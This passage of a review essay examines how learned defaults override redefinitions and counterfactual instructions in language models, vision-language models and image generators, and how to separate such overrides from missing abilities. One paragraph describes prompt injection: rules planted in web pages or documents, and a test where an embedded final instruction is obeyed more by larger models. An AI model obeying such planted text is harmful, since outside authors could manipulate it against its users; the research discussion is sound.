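Thota and colleagues write that all three models did worst on redefinitions, but their table doesn't quite support this. ChatGPT scored lower on ambiguous hardware terms, at 83.3%, and the other two models did as badly on questions with missing information as on redefinitions. The study shows that such errors still occurred in capable models in early 2026, but it is far too small to show how often they occur or whether redefinitions are especially difficult.

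In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One of the failed questions redefined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under the new definition this becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true, because either A or its opposite must hold. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, which is correct only under the usual definition.

### A definition that one sentence can undo

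Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, measured how firmly a model keeps to a new definition. They told Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, to interpret one word as another, then gave it a sentence to complete. They redefined each of 30 words as each of the other 29, for a total of 870 redefinitions.

For example, a prompt might say that "letter" should be interpreted as "mouse" and ask the model to complete the sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the new word (here "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the usual word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2%.

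The researchers then placed another sentence between the definition and the question. An ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more likely completion again. The sentence "The letter eats crumbs", which agrees with the new definition, left the effect of the redefinition almost unchanged. Without a redefinition, such sentences had little effect.

This could have causes other than a strong default. The instruction covers how to interpret "letter" and doesn't forbid using "mouse" for a mouse, so completing the sentence with "mouse" isn't clearly an error. The model may also favour words it has just seen. Goworek and Dubossarsky found the same general pattern with other wordings of the instruction, including one that told the model to change how it read the words but not how it produced them. That suggests the probabilities measure something besides obedience to the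 definition.

The experiment also measured the probability of the next word directly, so the model could not reason first. A stronger model that restated the definition before answering might be much harder to sway. The result still matters for anyone who writes long prompts with invented rules, because ordinary wording later in the prompt can weaken a rule the model followed at first.

### Answering from a false passage

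Researchers used the term "cognitive inertia" for language models before An and colleagues applied it to image generators. In the paper introducing the benchmark *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used it for a model's difficulty with instructions that conflict with habits from fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on sample answers. Those answers are usually correct and neatly formatted, so the benchmark's 1,012 questions ask for things such as deliberate typing errors, or long advice without lists or paragraph breaks.

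In the type of task closest to a counterfactual prompt, the model must answer only from a passage that contains a false statement. One passage says that H. G. Wells wrote *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, and the question is who wrote it according to the passage. The model must answer Wells instead of its learned default, Arthur Conan Doyle.

On the 54 English questions of this type, Claude 4 Opus scored 85%, OpenAI's o3 82%, GPT-5 77% and GPT-4.1 64%. Models that reasoned before answering scored higher than closely related versions that did not. The largest Qwen3 model scored 69% with reasoning and 52% without, and a smaller one scored 72% with reasoning and 46% without.

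Zhang and colleagues list an error under this type in which Claude 4 Opus was told to add the letter b to the end of every word in a description of China's Grand Canal and missed some of the words. This mistake has nothing to do with believing a false statement. The type evidently includes both conflicts with knowledge and other awkward constraints, so its scores don't measure reversion alone.

A different type of question produced a much clearer case of cognitive inertia. Doubao-1.6, a ByteDance model, received five easy questions with an instruction to get only one of them right. It answered all five correctly, including Tokyo for the capital of Japan and 27 for 9 × 3. Giving a wrong answer to such questions takes no special knowledge or skill, so the most plausible cause is the model's habit of answering correctly, although it may have misread the instruction.

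Models could avoid most of the failures across the benchmark when given enough attempts. When Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of the five models they tested this way scored about 90 or more. This method also rewards lucky answers, but a model that never followed such instructions would not improve much.

### When rejecting a redefinition is reasonable

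These tests treat the usual meaning as the wrong answer, but a model can have good reasons to keep it. In the logic test, for example, the prompt said that a NAND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which describes an AND gate. Claude rejected this and used the standard definition. It failed to follow the instruction if the user was setting up an exercise, but correcting the mistake was more helpful if the user had confused the two gates.

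The same test rewards that behaviour on another prompt, which cites a false "Reverse Absorption Law", A + AB = B, that a model must reject to pass. A model can tell only from the wording whether an unusual statement is a definition to adopt or a mistake to correct, and the wording isn't always clear. Thota and colleagues describe the AB prompt both as a definition and as the bare equation AB = A + B. If it is an equation about ordinary "and" and "or", it holds whenever A equals B, and AB + A′B still simplifies to B, so ChatGPT and Gemini would have been right.

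Training models to accept all redefinitions might also create a security risk. Models often read web pages and documents written by people other than the user, and a model that adopted every new rule in them would be easy to manipulate. Another winning task in the Inverse Scaling contest tests for this. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalise sentences without obeying any instructions in them, and the last sentence is itself an instruction. Beyond a certain amount of training, models became more likely to obey it. A model can thus fail by following text in its prompt too readily as well as by ignoring it.

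None of this excuses answering 3 after "Redefine π as 462". That prompt is explicit, the redefinition is harmless, and human reviewers agreed with the intended answer on every question they checked. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* points out that contracts and technical manuals often give familiar words special meanings, so a model that can't adopt them is less useful. In unclear cases, a good response would state the conflict and answer under the new definition.

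Ignoring a redefinition is harder to defend in image generators, because a request to draw a world in which red things are heavy can't easily be mistaken for a factual error. When a generator returns only a picture, the user also can't tell a deliberate correction from a failure to apply the rule.

### Where image generators differ

The first step, taking in the rule, is similar for both kinds of model because many current generators use a language model to read the prompt. A model that stops applying a definition after one ordinary sentence could probably fail to apply an invented law in a long image prompt. This is a guess, because none of these experiments tested generators.

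The next step is to work out what the rule implies. A language model can write "the feather is red, so it is heavy, so its pan hangs lower" and then use those words as it continues, which often helps. Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a version of the card game SET with one altered rule, and it scored 21% without step-by-step reasoning and 61% with it. Generators with a reasoning mode can get some of the same benefit, as BAGEL did with chains of arbitrary symbols.

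Language models and image generators differ most when they produce the answer. A language model that has reached the right conclusion can easily express it, because writing "4" is no harder than writing "3". An image generator still has to turn the conclusion into shapes and positions. GPT-6-astra's near-perfect score on Redefine therefore does not reliably predict how well a generator would draw a redefined world.

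A language model can then compare its answer with the rule, since both are text, but this check is not always reliable. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an older model, on sets of contradictory premises, such as "A implies B", "A" and "not B". The expected response was to stop and answer "false" to every question. GPT-4o did so in 56% of cases. In others, it often noted the contradiction in writing and still concluded B. The check is even harder for a generator, because some model has to recognise from the finished picture that the wrong pan is lower. Such feedback helped Nano Banana Pro and BAGEL only slightly on GENIUS.

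The idea that a default competes with evidence in the prompt carries over well to image and video generators. It explains why demonstrations help language models, and researchers have tried demonstrations on vision-language models too. The foo and bar labels serve the same purpose as the symbols in GENIUS that have no fixed meaning.

The trend with size applies less well to generators. On Redefine, larger language models in the same family did worse, at least until recently. In CF-World, the generators that drew ordinary scenes best also tended to draw altered ones best, but they differed in much more than size. A fair comparison would need several sizes of one generator, all trained on the same data, and a count of how often each drew the familiar result.

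## Vision-language models that report the usual number of legs

A vision-language model can ignore a picture, much as a language model ignores a sentence when it answers 3 after "Redefine π as 462". Asked how many legs a three-legged chicken in a photograph has, a vision-language model will usually answer two.

The question introduces no invented rule, so these errors can't come from misreading one. To test whether a model could have counted the legs, researchers put solved examples in the prompt. In large models, the examples correct many of the errors, so a learned default was probably overriding an ability the models already had.

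### Shortcuts and overrides

An earlier form of the problem appeared in image classifiers, networks that assign each picture a label. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested them on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly saw a cat, while standard classifiers mostly labeled it an elephant. Texture had usually been enough to identify the objects in their training pictures.

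In the 2020 review *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues called such a rule a *shortcut*. A shortcut works on ordinary data but fails when the usual correlation does not hold.

A shortcut differs from a default that overrides an explicit instruction. Nobody had told the classifiers to go by shape, and they may never have learned to do so reliably. With legs, the shortcut is to recognise the animal and recall how many legs it normally has, which works for nearly every photograph. A model might do this because it can't count legs, or because it relies on recall even when it could have counted, and only the second is an override.

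### One leg too many

Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five leading models of the time in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), showing them pictures of familiar things with one detail changed. They used an image generator to add a third leg to 23 kinds of bird and a fifth leg to 68 kinds of mammal. Other pictures showed an Adidas shoe with a fourth stripe, a flag missing a star or a chessboard missing a piece.

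All five models answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly, but they averaged 17% on the benchmark's main questions. Their average falls to 11% without the yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which guessing would score 50%.

Accuracy on leg counts was 2.1%, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number. This suggests reversion, but a model that failed to detect the extra leg would give the same answer.

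Newer models did little better on legs. GPT-5 scored 4.8% and Grok 4 scored 2.6%, although GPT-5 answered correctly for 85% of the altered chessboards. Moondream, which has only 2 billion parameters but was specially trained to count, scored 74% on legs, so the extra legs are visible enough for a small model to count.

Vo and colleagues also put two labelled examples in the prompt, one animal with four legs and one with five. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 25%, but the accuracy of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its output sometimes included doubts about whether the labels were right.

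They then added a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs. This cut the share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number from 97% to 13%, but the model still counted correctly only 8% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 61% of the time, though a model that has ruled out four can do well on mammals just by repeating the number five from the example.

Another experiment examined the image encoder of a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision. A simple classifier using the encoder's output could tell four-legged animals from five-legged ones 95% of the time. The complete model performed at chance and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language part of the model overrides what the image part has detected.

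A control in the same experiment weakens this conclusion. The complete model scored only 66% when asked to tell four plain rectangles from five, although the classifier scored 99%. Rectangles have no usual number, so this model evidently had trouble using what its encoder detected even when there was no default answer to compete with it.

### More kinds of change, and newer models

For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of ordinary and edited pictures. Many of the edits changed a count by more than one, as in a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels, so a model that missed one extra part would still not arrive at the usual number. Each question offered four answers, including the usual number and the correct one.

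Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. On the edited pictures, they chose the usual number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time. The usual number therefore made up 77% of the errors, compared with a third if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options.

Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on ordinary pictures and 47.5% on edited ones. The best model on edited pictures, the open Gemma-4-31B, scored 64.6%. All these scores are with reasoning switched off, but switching it on for four open models raised their average by only 3.8 points.

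People scored 98.9% on ordinary pictures and 97.5% on edited ones. The comparison with the models slightly favours people, who knew what to expect because they first had to pass a trial in which six of the ten pictures showed unusual numbers. At first the models had no such warning, but when Alzahrani and colleagues told them that some images had been altered, their average on edited pictures rose only to 53.8%.

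The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with parts removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook than an added one. The usual number is also a more reasonable guess when a leg is missing, because the leg could be hidden behind the animal's body.

Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture itself seems to evoke the usual number. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which fits this explanation.

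The effect of model size is less clear. In Vo and colleagues' tests, larger open models gave the usual answer more often than smaller ones, much as larger language models once did on redefined words. In CounterCount, larger models mostly did better than smaller ones in the same family, but Gemma-3 was the exception.

### Demonstrations as a test of ability

Neither benchmark shows how often the models could have counted correctly. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* by putting demonstrations in the prompt, each a picture with the question and the correct answer. A few demonstrations can show a model that the task is to look at the picture, but they are unlikely to teach it to see something it couldn't see before. If they correct an error, the model probably already had the ability.

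The study used five tasks: counting an animal's legs, naming its colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. Each task had three settings:

- *Complex* pictures are realistic, and consist of 650 ordinary and 510 counterfactual examples. In one of the counterfactual examples, a stop sign is a diamond instead of an octagon.
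- *Simple* pictures show plain shapes or arrows, for which no answer is more usual than another.
- *No-prior* pictures are also plain, but the question hides what it refers to. It might ask for the number of "target shapes", and only the demonstrations reveal that the targets are circles.

The simple setting is a better prior-free control than the no-prior setting, because a model can't reliably answer the no-prior questions without demonstrations. Without any demonstrations, the open model Qwen3-VL 32B counted up to eight circles correctly 94% of the time, but it was right only 4% of the time on animals with altered numbers of legs.

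Gemini generated or redrew both the ordinary and the counterfactual pictures, so the models could not use signs of image generation to tell them apart. Wang and colleagues then gave the models up to 32 demonstrations before each question. As far as possible, each answer appeared equally often in the demonstrations, and half of those in the complex setting were counterfactual. The researchers repeated each question with ten different sets of demonstrations.

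### Why the gains point to an override

With 16 demonstrations, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 235B rose by 27.2 percentage points on counterfactual pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This would be expected if the model had begun to rely on the picture instead of its default. If the demonstrations had mainly taught it how to format its answers, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of picture, and if they had taught it to expect strange answers, it should have started giving them for ordinary animals too.

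Qwen3-VL 32B's score rose by 15.1 points on counterfactual pictures and fell by 1.6 points on ordinary ones. Ordinary pictures left less room for improvement, but the model started at 87% on them and could still have gained 13 points.

The content of the demonstrations also mattered. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs, over ordinary and altered animals together, was 32% without demonstrations and 54% with 16. When blank images replaced the pictures in the demonstrations, accuracy was only 28%, so the longer prompt didn't cause the improvement. Demonstrations of counting plain shapes raised accuracy from 32% to 44%, and they can't have done so by teaching the model to expect altered animals, because they contain none.

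The table shows how 16 demonstrations changed accuracy on each task, in percentage points, for a small and a large version of Qwen3-VL.

| Task | 8B, counterfactual | 8B, ordinary | 235B, counterfactual | 235B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg counting | +8.6 | 0.0 | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Animal colour | +6.7 | +3.3 | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Sign shape | +4.8 | +7.5 | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction | −11.5 | +0.5 | +39.8 | +3.0 |
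| Relative position | −3.4 | +7.8 | +12.3 | +2.9 |

The large model's results in the table, weighted by the number of pictures, average about 23 points on counterfactual pictures and 1 point on ordinary ones. These averages are somewhat lower than the totals the paper reports, but they show the same asymmetry.

The biggest gain, on the direction task, is the least convincing. Every counterfactual picture in that task shows an object facing up or down, and no ordinary picture does. The demonstrations may therefore have helped partly by making the rare answers "up" and "down" seem more likely.

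The paper's figures conflict, at least for the 32B model, on whether demonstrations reduce leg-counting accuracy on ordinary animals. It reports losses of 6.3 points for the 235B model and 7.0 for the 32B model. But the 32B model's overall accuracy on legs rose from 33.0% to 53.7%, and its accuracy on altered animals rose from 4.2% to 35.8%. With 90 ordinary and 110 altered pictures, its accuracy on ordinary animals must also have risen, from about 68% to 76%. It would be worth checking how demonstrations affect ordinary pictures before using them for counting.

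### Small models and weak skills

In three of the five tasks, the 8B model gained at least as much on ordinary pictures as on counterfactual ones, which suggests that it mostly learned the format. Wang and colleagues also used the simple pictures to test 32 demonstrations with shuffled answers. The 235B model's accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, while the accuracy of the smallest model, with 2B parameters, barely changed. The smallest model apparently made little use of the demonstrations' content, much as small language models hardly reacted to swapped labels.

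Demonstrations also did little for skills that were already weak. Wang and colleagues tested this with pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes, which vision-language models often miscount even though there is no usual number to fall back on. The demonstrations made counting more accurate for some numbers and less accurate for others, including 10 and 15. On altered animals, they helped less with four or five legs than with fewer.

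When a model has a default answer, a lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the default may be too strong for 16 demonstrations to overcome. The plain shapes have no such default, so they are the study's best evidence that demonstrations don't give a model an ability it lacks.

Models of about 30 billion parameters from five families all improved on the complex pictures, by 9.7 to 30.3 points. Qwen3.5 27B gained the most, but part of its gain probably came from learning what the question meant. Its accuracy also rose from 15% to 99.9% on the simple direction task, where no default applies.

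These results seem to conflict with o4-mini's poor response to examples. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to giving the model too few examples, with too little variety in their answers. Their explanation is plausible, but they tested only open models, so it is unclear whether more examples would have helped o4-mini.

Using demonstrations as a remedy requires no retraining, but it does require correctly labelled pictures for the same kind of task, and it makes every request slower and more expensive. The choice of pictures also matters. Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on legs had a standard deviation of 15 points across sets of demonstrations.

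### From "peacock" to "leg"

Wang and colleagues also examined which parts of a picture influence the answer. A vision-language model divides a picture into patches, and decoding methods can find words that match the model's internal representation of each patch. In a picture of a three-legged peacock, some patches decode as "peacock" and others as "leg".

With 16 demonstrations, attention shifted from patches that identify the animal to patches that show the evidence. In Qwen3-VL 32B, average attention fell by 0.0029 per identifying patch and rose by 0.0012 per evidence patch. These changes are substantial, since each of the picture's 256 patches would get only 0.0039 if attention were spread evenly.

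To test whether the shift in attention caused the better answers, the researchers removed the demonstrations and blocked the model from using the identifying patches while it answered. Accuracy on legs rose from 32% to 46%, while blocking the same number of randomly chosen patches lowered it to 28%. On colours, blocking the identifying patches gave 95% accuracy, compared with 92% for demonstrations.

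Recognising the animal therefore causes some of the errors. The intervention is stronger evidence than the scattered attention in BAGEL because it targeted the source of the default and included a control.

Alzahrani and colleagues instead increased attention to the parts the model had to count. Accuracy on edited pictures rose by only 3.3 points on average, even though they picked the best of 12 settings for each model. Weakening the default may work better than increasing attention to those parts, but the two studies used different pictures and mostly different models.

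### Counterfactual pictures that Gemini failed to produce

Wang and colleagues made their counterfactual pictures by asking Gemini to edit ordinary ones, which gives some indication of how well an image generator handles such requests. Two people checked every picture without knowing which answer it was meant to show. The researchers kept a picture only if both chose the intended answer and found the quality good enough.

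| Requested change | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legs | 110 | 192 | 36.4% |
| Relative position | 80 | 128 | 38.5% |
| Direction | 80 | 78 | 50.6% |
| Animal colour | 120 | 15 | 88.9% |
| Sign shape | 120 | 13 | 90.2% |
| All | 510 | 426 | 54.5% |

The 45.5% rejection rate doesn't measure how often Gemini reverted to its defaults, because the reviewers also rejected pictures that were blurred or cropped, had visible traces of editing, or allowed more than one answer. A picture of a five-legged dog with two overlapping legs would fail the check even though Gemini had followed the request. The rate may also include good pictures, since the researchers kept at most 40 per answer, the totals for each task match that limit exactly, and the paper doesn't explain whether surplus pictures count as rejected.

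Wang and colleagues consider the low rates consistent with a preference for familiar pictures, but the differences between tasks suggest that this is at most part of the explanation. A green flamingo and a diamond-shaped stop sign are about as unfamiliar as a five-legged dog, yet Gemini's colour and shape edits passed about 90% of the time. The edits with low acceptance rates required an exact number of parts or an exact placement, which may be hard for a generator even when the result is a familiar picture. Acceptance rates for similar edits with familiar results would help settle this, but they report rates only for the counterfactual pictures.

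Vo and colleagues describe a clearer case of reversion. When they asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five rings in its logo, it often drew the usual four, though they don't report the exact rate.

### Conflict with a picture and conflict with a text

In the leg-counting tests, the learned default competes with what the picture shows, as it does when a vision-language model judges generated pictures. In image generation, the default competes with the text, and the generator has no picture of the correct result to work from. Evidence that a model can detect a third leg therefore doesn't imply that a generator could draw one.

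A vision-language model's prior knowledge can also conflict with the text of a prompt. Alam (2026), in *Beyond Perception Errors*, showed 14 models the final positions of simple board games and asked who had won or lost. One version of the prompt gave the usual rule, for example that three in a row wins at noughts and crosses, and another reversed it so that three in a row loses. Both versions used the same pictures, so they make a good matched control.

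The models averaged 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, where guessing would score 50%. Some did much worse than guessing. Molmo2-4B scored 34.1% under the reversed rules, so it must often have named the player who would have won or lost under the usual rules.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with the invented words "KAP" and "POM". Accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%, only 2.3 points below accuracy under the usual rules. When the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, accuracy fell back to 53.5%. The models could apply the reversed rule fairly well as long as the words did not evoke winning and losing. This is strong evidence of an override in the kind of conflict that an invented rule creates in an image generator.

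Written reasoning also helped much more here than in CounterCount. It raised accuracy under the reversed rules from 52.5% to 74.1%, although accuracy under the usual rules was still 11 points higher. A likely reason is that a model can apply a stated rule by working through it in words, but writing more doesn't necessarily make it check the picture again.

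## How to tell a learned default from a missing ability

Suppose a prompt states that iron floats, and a generator draws an iron ball at the bottom of a tank. The picture alone doesn't show whether a learned default overrode the instruction or the model lacked the ability to follow it.

### Seven tests and their weak points

The experiments on generators, language models and vision-language models provide seven tests for separating these causes. None of them is decisive alone.

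| Test | Result that supports an override | Result that supports a missing ability | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control: the same kind of rule, with the usual outcome as the right answer | The model passes the control and fails the altered item | It fails both about equally often | A model that ignores the rule also passes the control |
| Prior-free control: invented objects or symbols replace familiar ones | It passes | It fails | Invented objects may be easier or harder to draw for other reasons |
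| Direction of errors: a count of what the wrong pictures show | The usual outcome accounts for far more errors than chance would give | Errors spread over all the wrong outcomes | A model that misses the rule also draws the usual outcome |
| Comprehension question: the model states in text what the picture should show | It answers correctly but draws the usual outcome | It answers wrongly | Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and the model may still lack the skill to draw it |
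| Second input channel: a drawing or extra frames convey the result | It succeeds with the drawing and fails with text | It fails with both | The drawing spares the model an inference, and some models make poor use of drawings |
| Demonstrations: solved examples in the prompt | Gains occur mainly on altered items | Nothing improves, even where no default applies | Examples can teach the task or make odd answers seem likely |
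| Sweep over seeds: many images per prompt, with and without the rule | The rule makes the requested outcome more common, but the usual one still dominates | The requested outcome is no more common with the rule than without it | A very strong default can hide an ability |

The two controls work best together. A generator that doesn't process the rule will pass the matched control and fail the altered item, which looks like a learned default overriding the rule. But it will fail the prior-free control, because invented materials have no usual outcome for it to reproduce.

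The comprehension question and the second channel each rule out only one kind of missing ability. A model could pass both tests and still be unable to turn its conclusion into shapes and positions, as may happen when it draws clock hands.

The seed test needs more images than most studies use. If none of 20 images shows the requested outcome, the true success rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit). With nine images, the limit is 28%.

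Stable averages are also not enough to tell a learned default from a missing ability. When Lei and colleagues repeated CF-World with five seeds on ten open models, the standard deviation of each model's average explicit score was only 0.005 to 0.023. The benchmark's averages are therefore reliable, but they don't show whether a model fails a given scenario every time or only with some seeds.

The index that Khanbayov and Kurban used to detect seed-dependent defaults can also miss a default shared by all seeds. On artificial data, a generator with one such default scored only 0.060, almost as low as random results, so a low index doesn't rule out a strong default.

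### Two generators with the same score

To see how the tests work together, suppose the altered prompts follow the pattern "In this world iron floats and cork sinks. Draw an iron ball in a tank of water." In each image, the ball can float, hang halfway down, lie on the bottom or hover above the water.

The matched control uses the ordinary rule that iron sinks and cork floats. The prior-free control uses two invented materials, veld and morrin. Each generator produces 100 images per condition.

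| Result | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under the altered rule | 40 | 40 |
| Correct under the ordinary rule | 90 | 45 |
| Correct with invented materials | 85 | 42 |
| Errors under the altered rule that show the usual outcome | 50 of 60 | 20 of 60 |

Generator A can follow this kind of rule in its images, since it succeeds 85 times with materials for which it has no learned default. It fails when the rule contradicts what it has learned about iron, and most of its errors show the ball on the bottom, which fits a learned default overriding the rule.

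Generator B does about equally badly in all three conditions. It puts the ball on the bottom in 20 of its 60 errors, as it would if it were guessing among the three wrong outcomes. It lacks an ability, so removing its default would barely help.

A simple model makes the comparison more precise. Wang and colleagues treat a vision-language model's answers as a mixture of strategies, such as recalling the usual answer or looking at the picture, and demonstrations as a way of shifting weight between them. In the same spirit, let q be the share of images in which the default takes over, and s the success rate with invented materials. If the generator applies the rule equally well to iron whenever the default doesn't take over, then

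correct under the altered rule = (1 − q) · s

correct under the ordinary rule = q + (1 − q) · s

For generator A, the first equation gives q = 1 − 0.40/0.85 = 0.53, so the default takes over in about half of the images. The second equation predicts a score of 93 under the ordinary rule, close to the actual 90. For generator B, q is 0.05 and the predicted score is 45, which matches the actual score. A prediction that was far off would probably mean that the two controls differ in difficulty, and the estimate of q would be unreliable.

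If the ball could only float or sink, the direction of errors wouldn't help distinguish the two generators. Every error by either one would show the ball on the bottom, so even a generator that guessed at random would seem to revert to its default whenever it was wrong. A two-outcome test can still reveal a default if the score falls clearly below the 50% expected from guessing. Otherwise, the test has to rely on the controls.

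### Weak skills and weak defaults

Many failures probably combine a learned default with a weak ability. A model that has learned a rule poorly can fall back on a default that a more capable model would easily override.

Suppose a generator can draw four outcomes and, without a rule, is three times as likely to draw the usual one as any one of the other three. The weights are then 3, 1, 1 and 1. If the requested outcome is one of the other three and the rule only doubles its weight, it appears in 2/7 of images, or 29%. The usual outcome appears in 43% and accounts for 60% of the errors.

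Most of these errors are reversions to the default, but removing the default would raise the success rate to only 40%. If the model grasped the rule better, so that the rule multiplied the weight by 20 instead of 2, the success rate would rise to 80% even with the default still in place.

A second generator could also score 29% if its default outcome had a weight of 100 and its rule multiplied the requested outcome's weight by 41. Removing its default would raise its score to 93%. The two generators therefore need opposite remedies despite having the same benchmark score.

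A single score can't separate a learned default from a missing ability because it combines the strength of the default, the effect of the rule, drawing skill and the judge's errors. If a model has a learned default and also lacks the ability, the tests may seem to conflict, but it can be true both that its errors lean towards the usual outcome and that it does poorly on the prior-free control.

Cazzaniga's clock experiment is a real example of equal scores with different defaults. On Magnific, Flux.3 and Ideogram 4.5 each produced no correct pictures from text and 7 out of 9 with the reference drawing. But Flux.3 had a far stronger default. When the prompt gave no time, it drew 10:10 on all 27 dials, while Ideogram did so on 6. On Higgsfield, the drawing helped Flux.3 much less, and it got 8 out of 18 pictures right while Ideogram got 17.

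### What a generator draws unprompted

These comparisons require knowing the model's default, which most benchmarks don't measure. They check whether a picture contains what the prompt requested, but not what the model added. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (Kasaei and Rohban, 2025) sorts these additions into objects, attributes and relations. For example, a model may add a rider to a horse (object), always make a wedding cake white and tiered (attribute), or always join a man and a dog by a leash (relation).

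Kasaei and Rohban call all of these hallucinations, although a white cake is a reversion only if the prompt asks for another colour.

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures both a generator's defaults and its abilities. The Does-It metric measures how varied the generator's pictures are when the prompt leaves an attribute open, and the Can-It metric measures how well it draws an attribute on request. A general prompt might be "A table in a living room", and the specific versions add "wooden", "glass" or "metal".

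A vision-language model scores each picture by its probability of answering "yes" to a question such as "Does this figure show a metal dining table?" The score for an attribute is its average over the pictures minus the average for the other attributes of the same type. If wood averages 0.9 and the other materials average 0.15, wood scores 0.75. The two summary metrics are

Does-It = 1 − average size of the attribute scores under general prompts (ignoring their sign)

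Can-It = average score of the requested attribute under specific prompts

A high Does-It value means that no attribute dominates by default. A high Can-It value means that requested attributes usually appear.

The benchmark covers 30 everyday concepts and 494 attributes, with 930 general and 14,641 specific prompts. The researchers generated 30 images for each specific prompt and the same total number of images for the general prompts. They tested two generations of Stable Diffusion (LDM2.1 and LDM3.5L), FLUX.1-dev and an in-house model, Flow-Int.

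| Generator | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues conclude that larger models are less varied by default but better at following requests. The evidence that size causes these differences is weak, because the four models also differ in design and training data, and the largest follows requests less well than LDM3.5L.

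A cleaner comparison comes from within Flow-Int, where raising the guidance strength from 2 to 7.5 lowered Does-It from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised Can-It from 0.261 to 0.315. Stronger guidance therefore strengthened both the model's defaults and its response to requests.

The two metrics are more useful for individual attributes. All four generators mostly drew passenger aircraft by default but drew military ones on request, so an instruction could overcome the default.

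When an attribute is rare both by default and on request, the cause is less clear. None of the models could draw an upside-down bowl, and FLUX.1-dev usually drew an intact umbrella when asked for a broken one. The intact umbrellas are consistent with a learned default overriding the prompt, but the model may also be bad at drawing broken ones. Smaller models drew some things that FLUX.1-dev could not, such as boats on land and curly-haired dogs.

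Some attributes appeared by default but rarely on request. LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings from general prompts but had difficulty when a prompt asked for them. It can draw closed wings and has no opposing default to overcome, so the problem probably lies in how it interprets the wording. It may associate the mention of wings with pictures of spread wings. Negation may fail in a similar way. All the models tended to draw pillows when asked for a bed "without pillows".

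The study also gives direct evidence of where defaults come from. Teotia and colleagues trained a version of Flow-Int on a known set of about 12 million captioned web images, and scored the attributes in those images the same way as in the generated ones. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85, but the same vision-language model scored both, so its biases may have inflated the figure. There were exceptions, such as flying birds, which were fairly common in the training images but rare in the generated ones.

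DIMCIM covers unusual but plausible requests, because the language model that generated its attributes left out combinations that seemed unnatural. It doesn't test altered rules.

### Judges that share the default

The main threat to all these tests is that the judge may have the same default as the generator. The judge could then misclassify a correctly floating iron ball as lying on the bottom. This problem may also have affected the GENIUS scores.

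Such misreadings can produce the same results as an override. Suppose a generator draws 100 pictures under the altered rule, of which 80 are correct, 10 show the usual outcome and 10 have other errors. If the judge mistakes half of the correct pictures for the usual outcome, the results will show 40 correct pictures and 60 errors, 50 of them usual outcomes. These match generator A's results, even though this generator followed the rule in 80 pictures. The controls wouldn't reveal the problem, because the judge's mistake wouldn't affect ordinary scenes or invented materials.

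Vision-language models make errors of this kind. When Vo and colleagues asked them yes-or-no questions about altered pictures, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models were right only 25% of the time, half the rate expected from guessing. Benchmark judges often answer similar questions. DIMCIM's scorer does too, but the risk is probably smaller there because the attributes it checks are plausible.

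The risk depends heavily on what the picture shows. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 answered 85% of questions about edited industrial images correctly but only 15% of counting questions, and when it miscounted, it nearly always gave the usual number. The other four models in the same results counted correctly 5% to 20% of the time. One overall figure for a judge's accuracy would not show this difference.

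These models had to answer without knowing the correct outcome, whereas judges often receive a description of it. The description might help judges notice an unusual detail or lead them to report one that isn't there. Judging altered-rule pictures requires taking both the picture and the text into account, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a benchmark of 1,804 judging tasks, found that even leading models struggle to do this.

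Lei and colleagues compared CF-World's judges with human ratings using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. The kappa between two people was 0.85.

| Pictures | Gemini 3 Pro and people | Qwen3-VL and people |
|---|---|---|
| Factual prompts | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Explicit counterfactual prompts | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Implicit counterfactual prompts | 0.70 | 0.70 |
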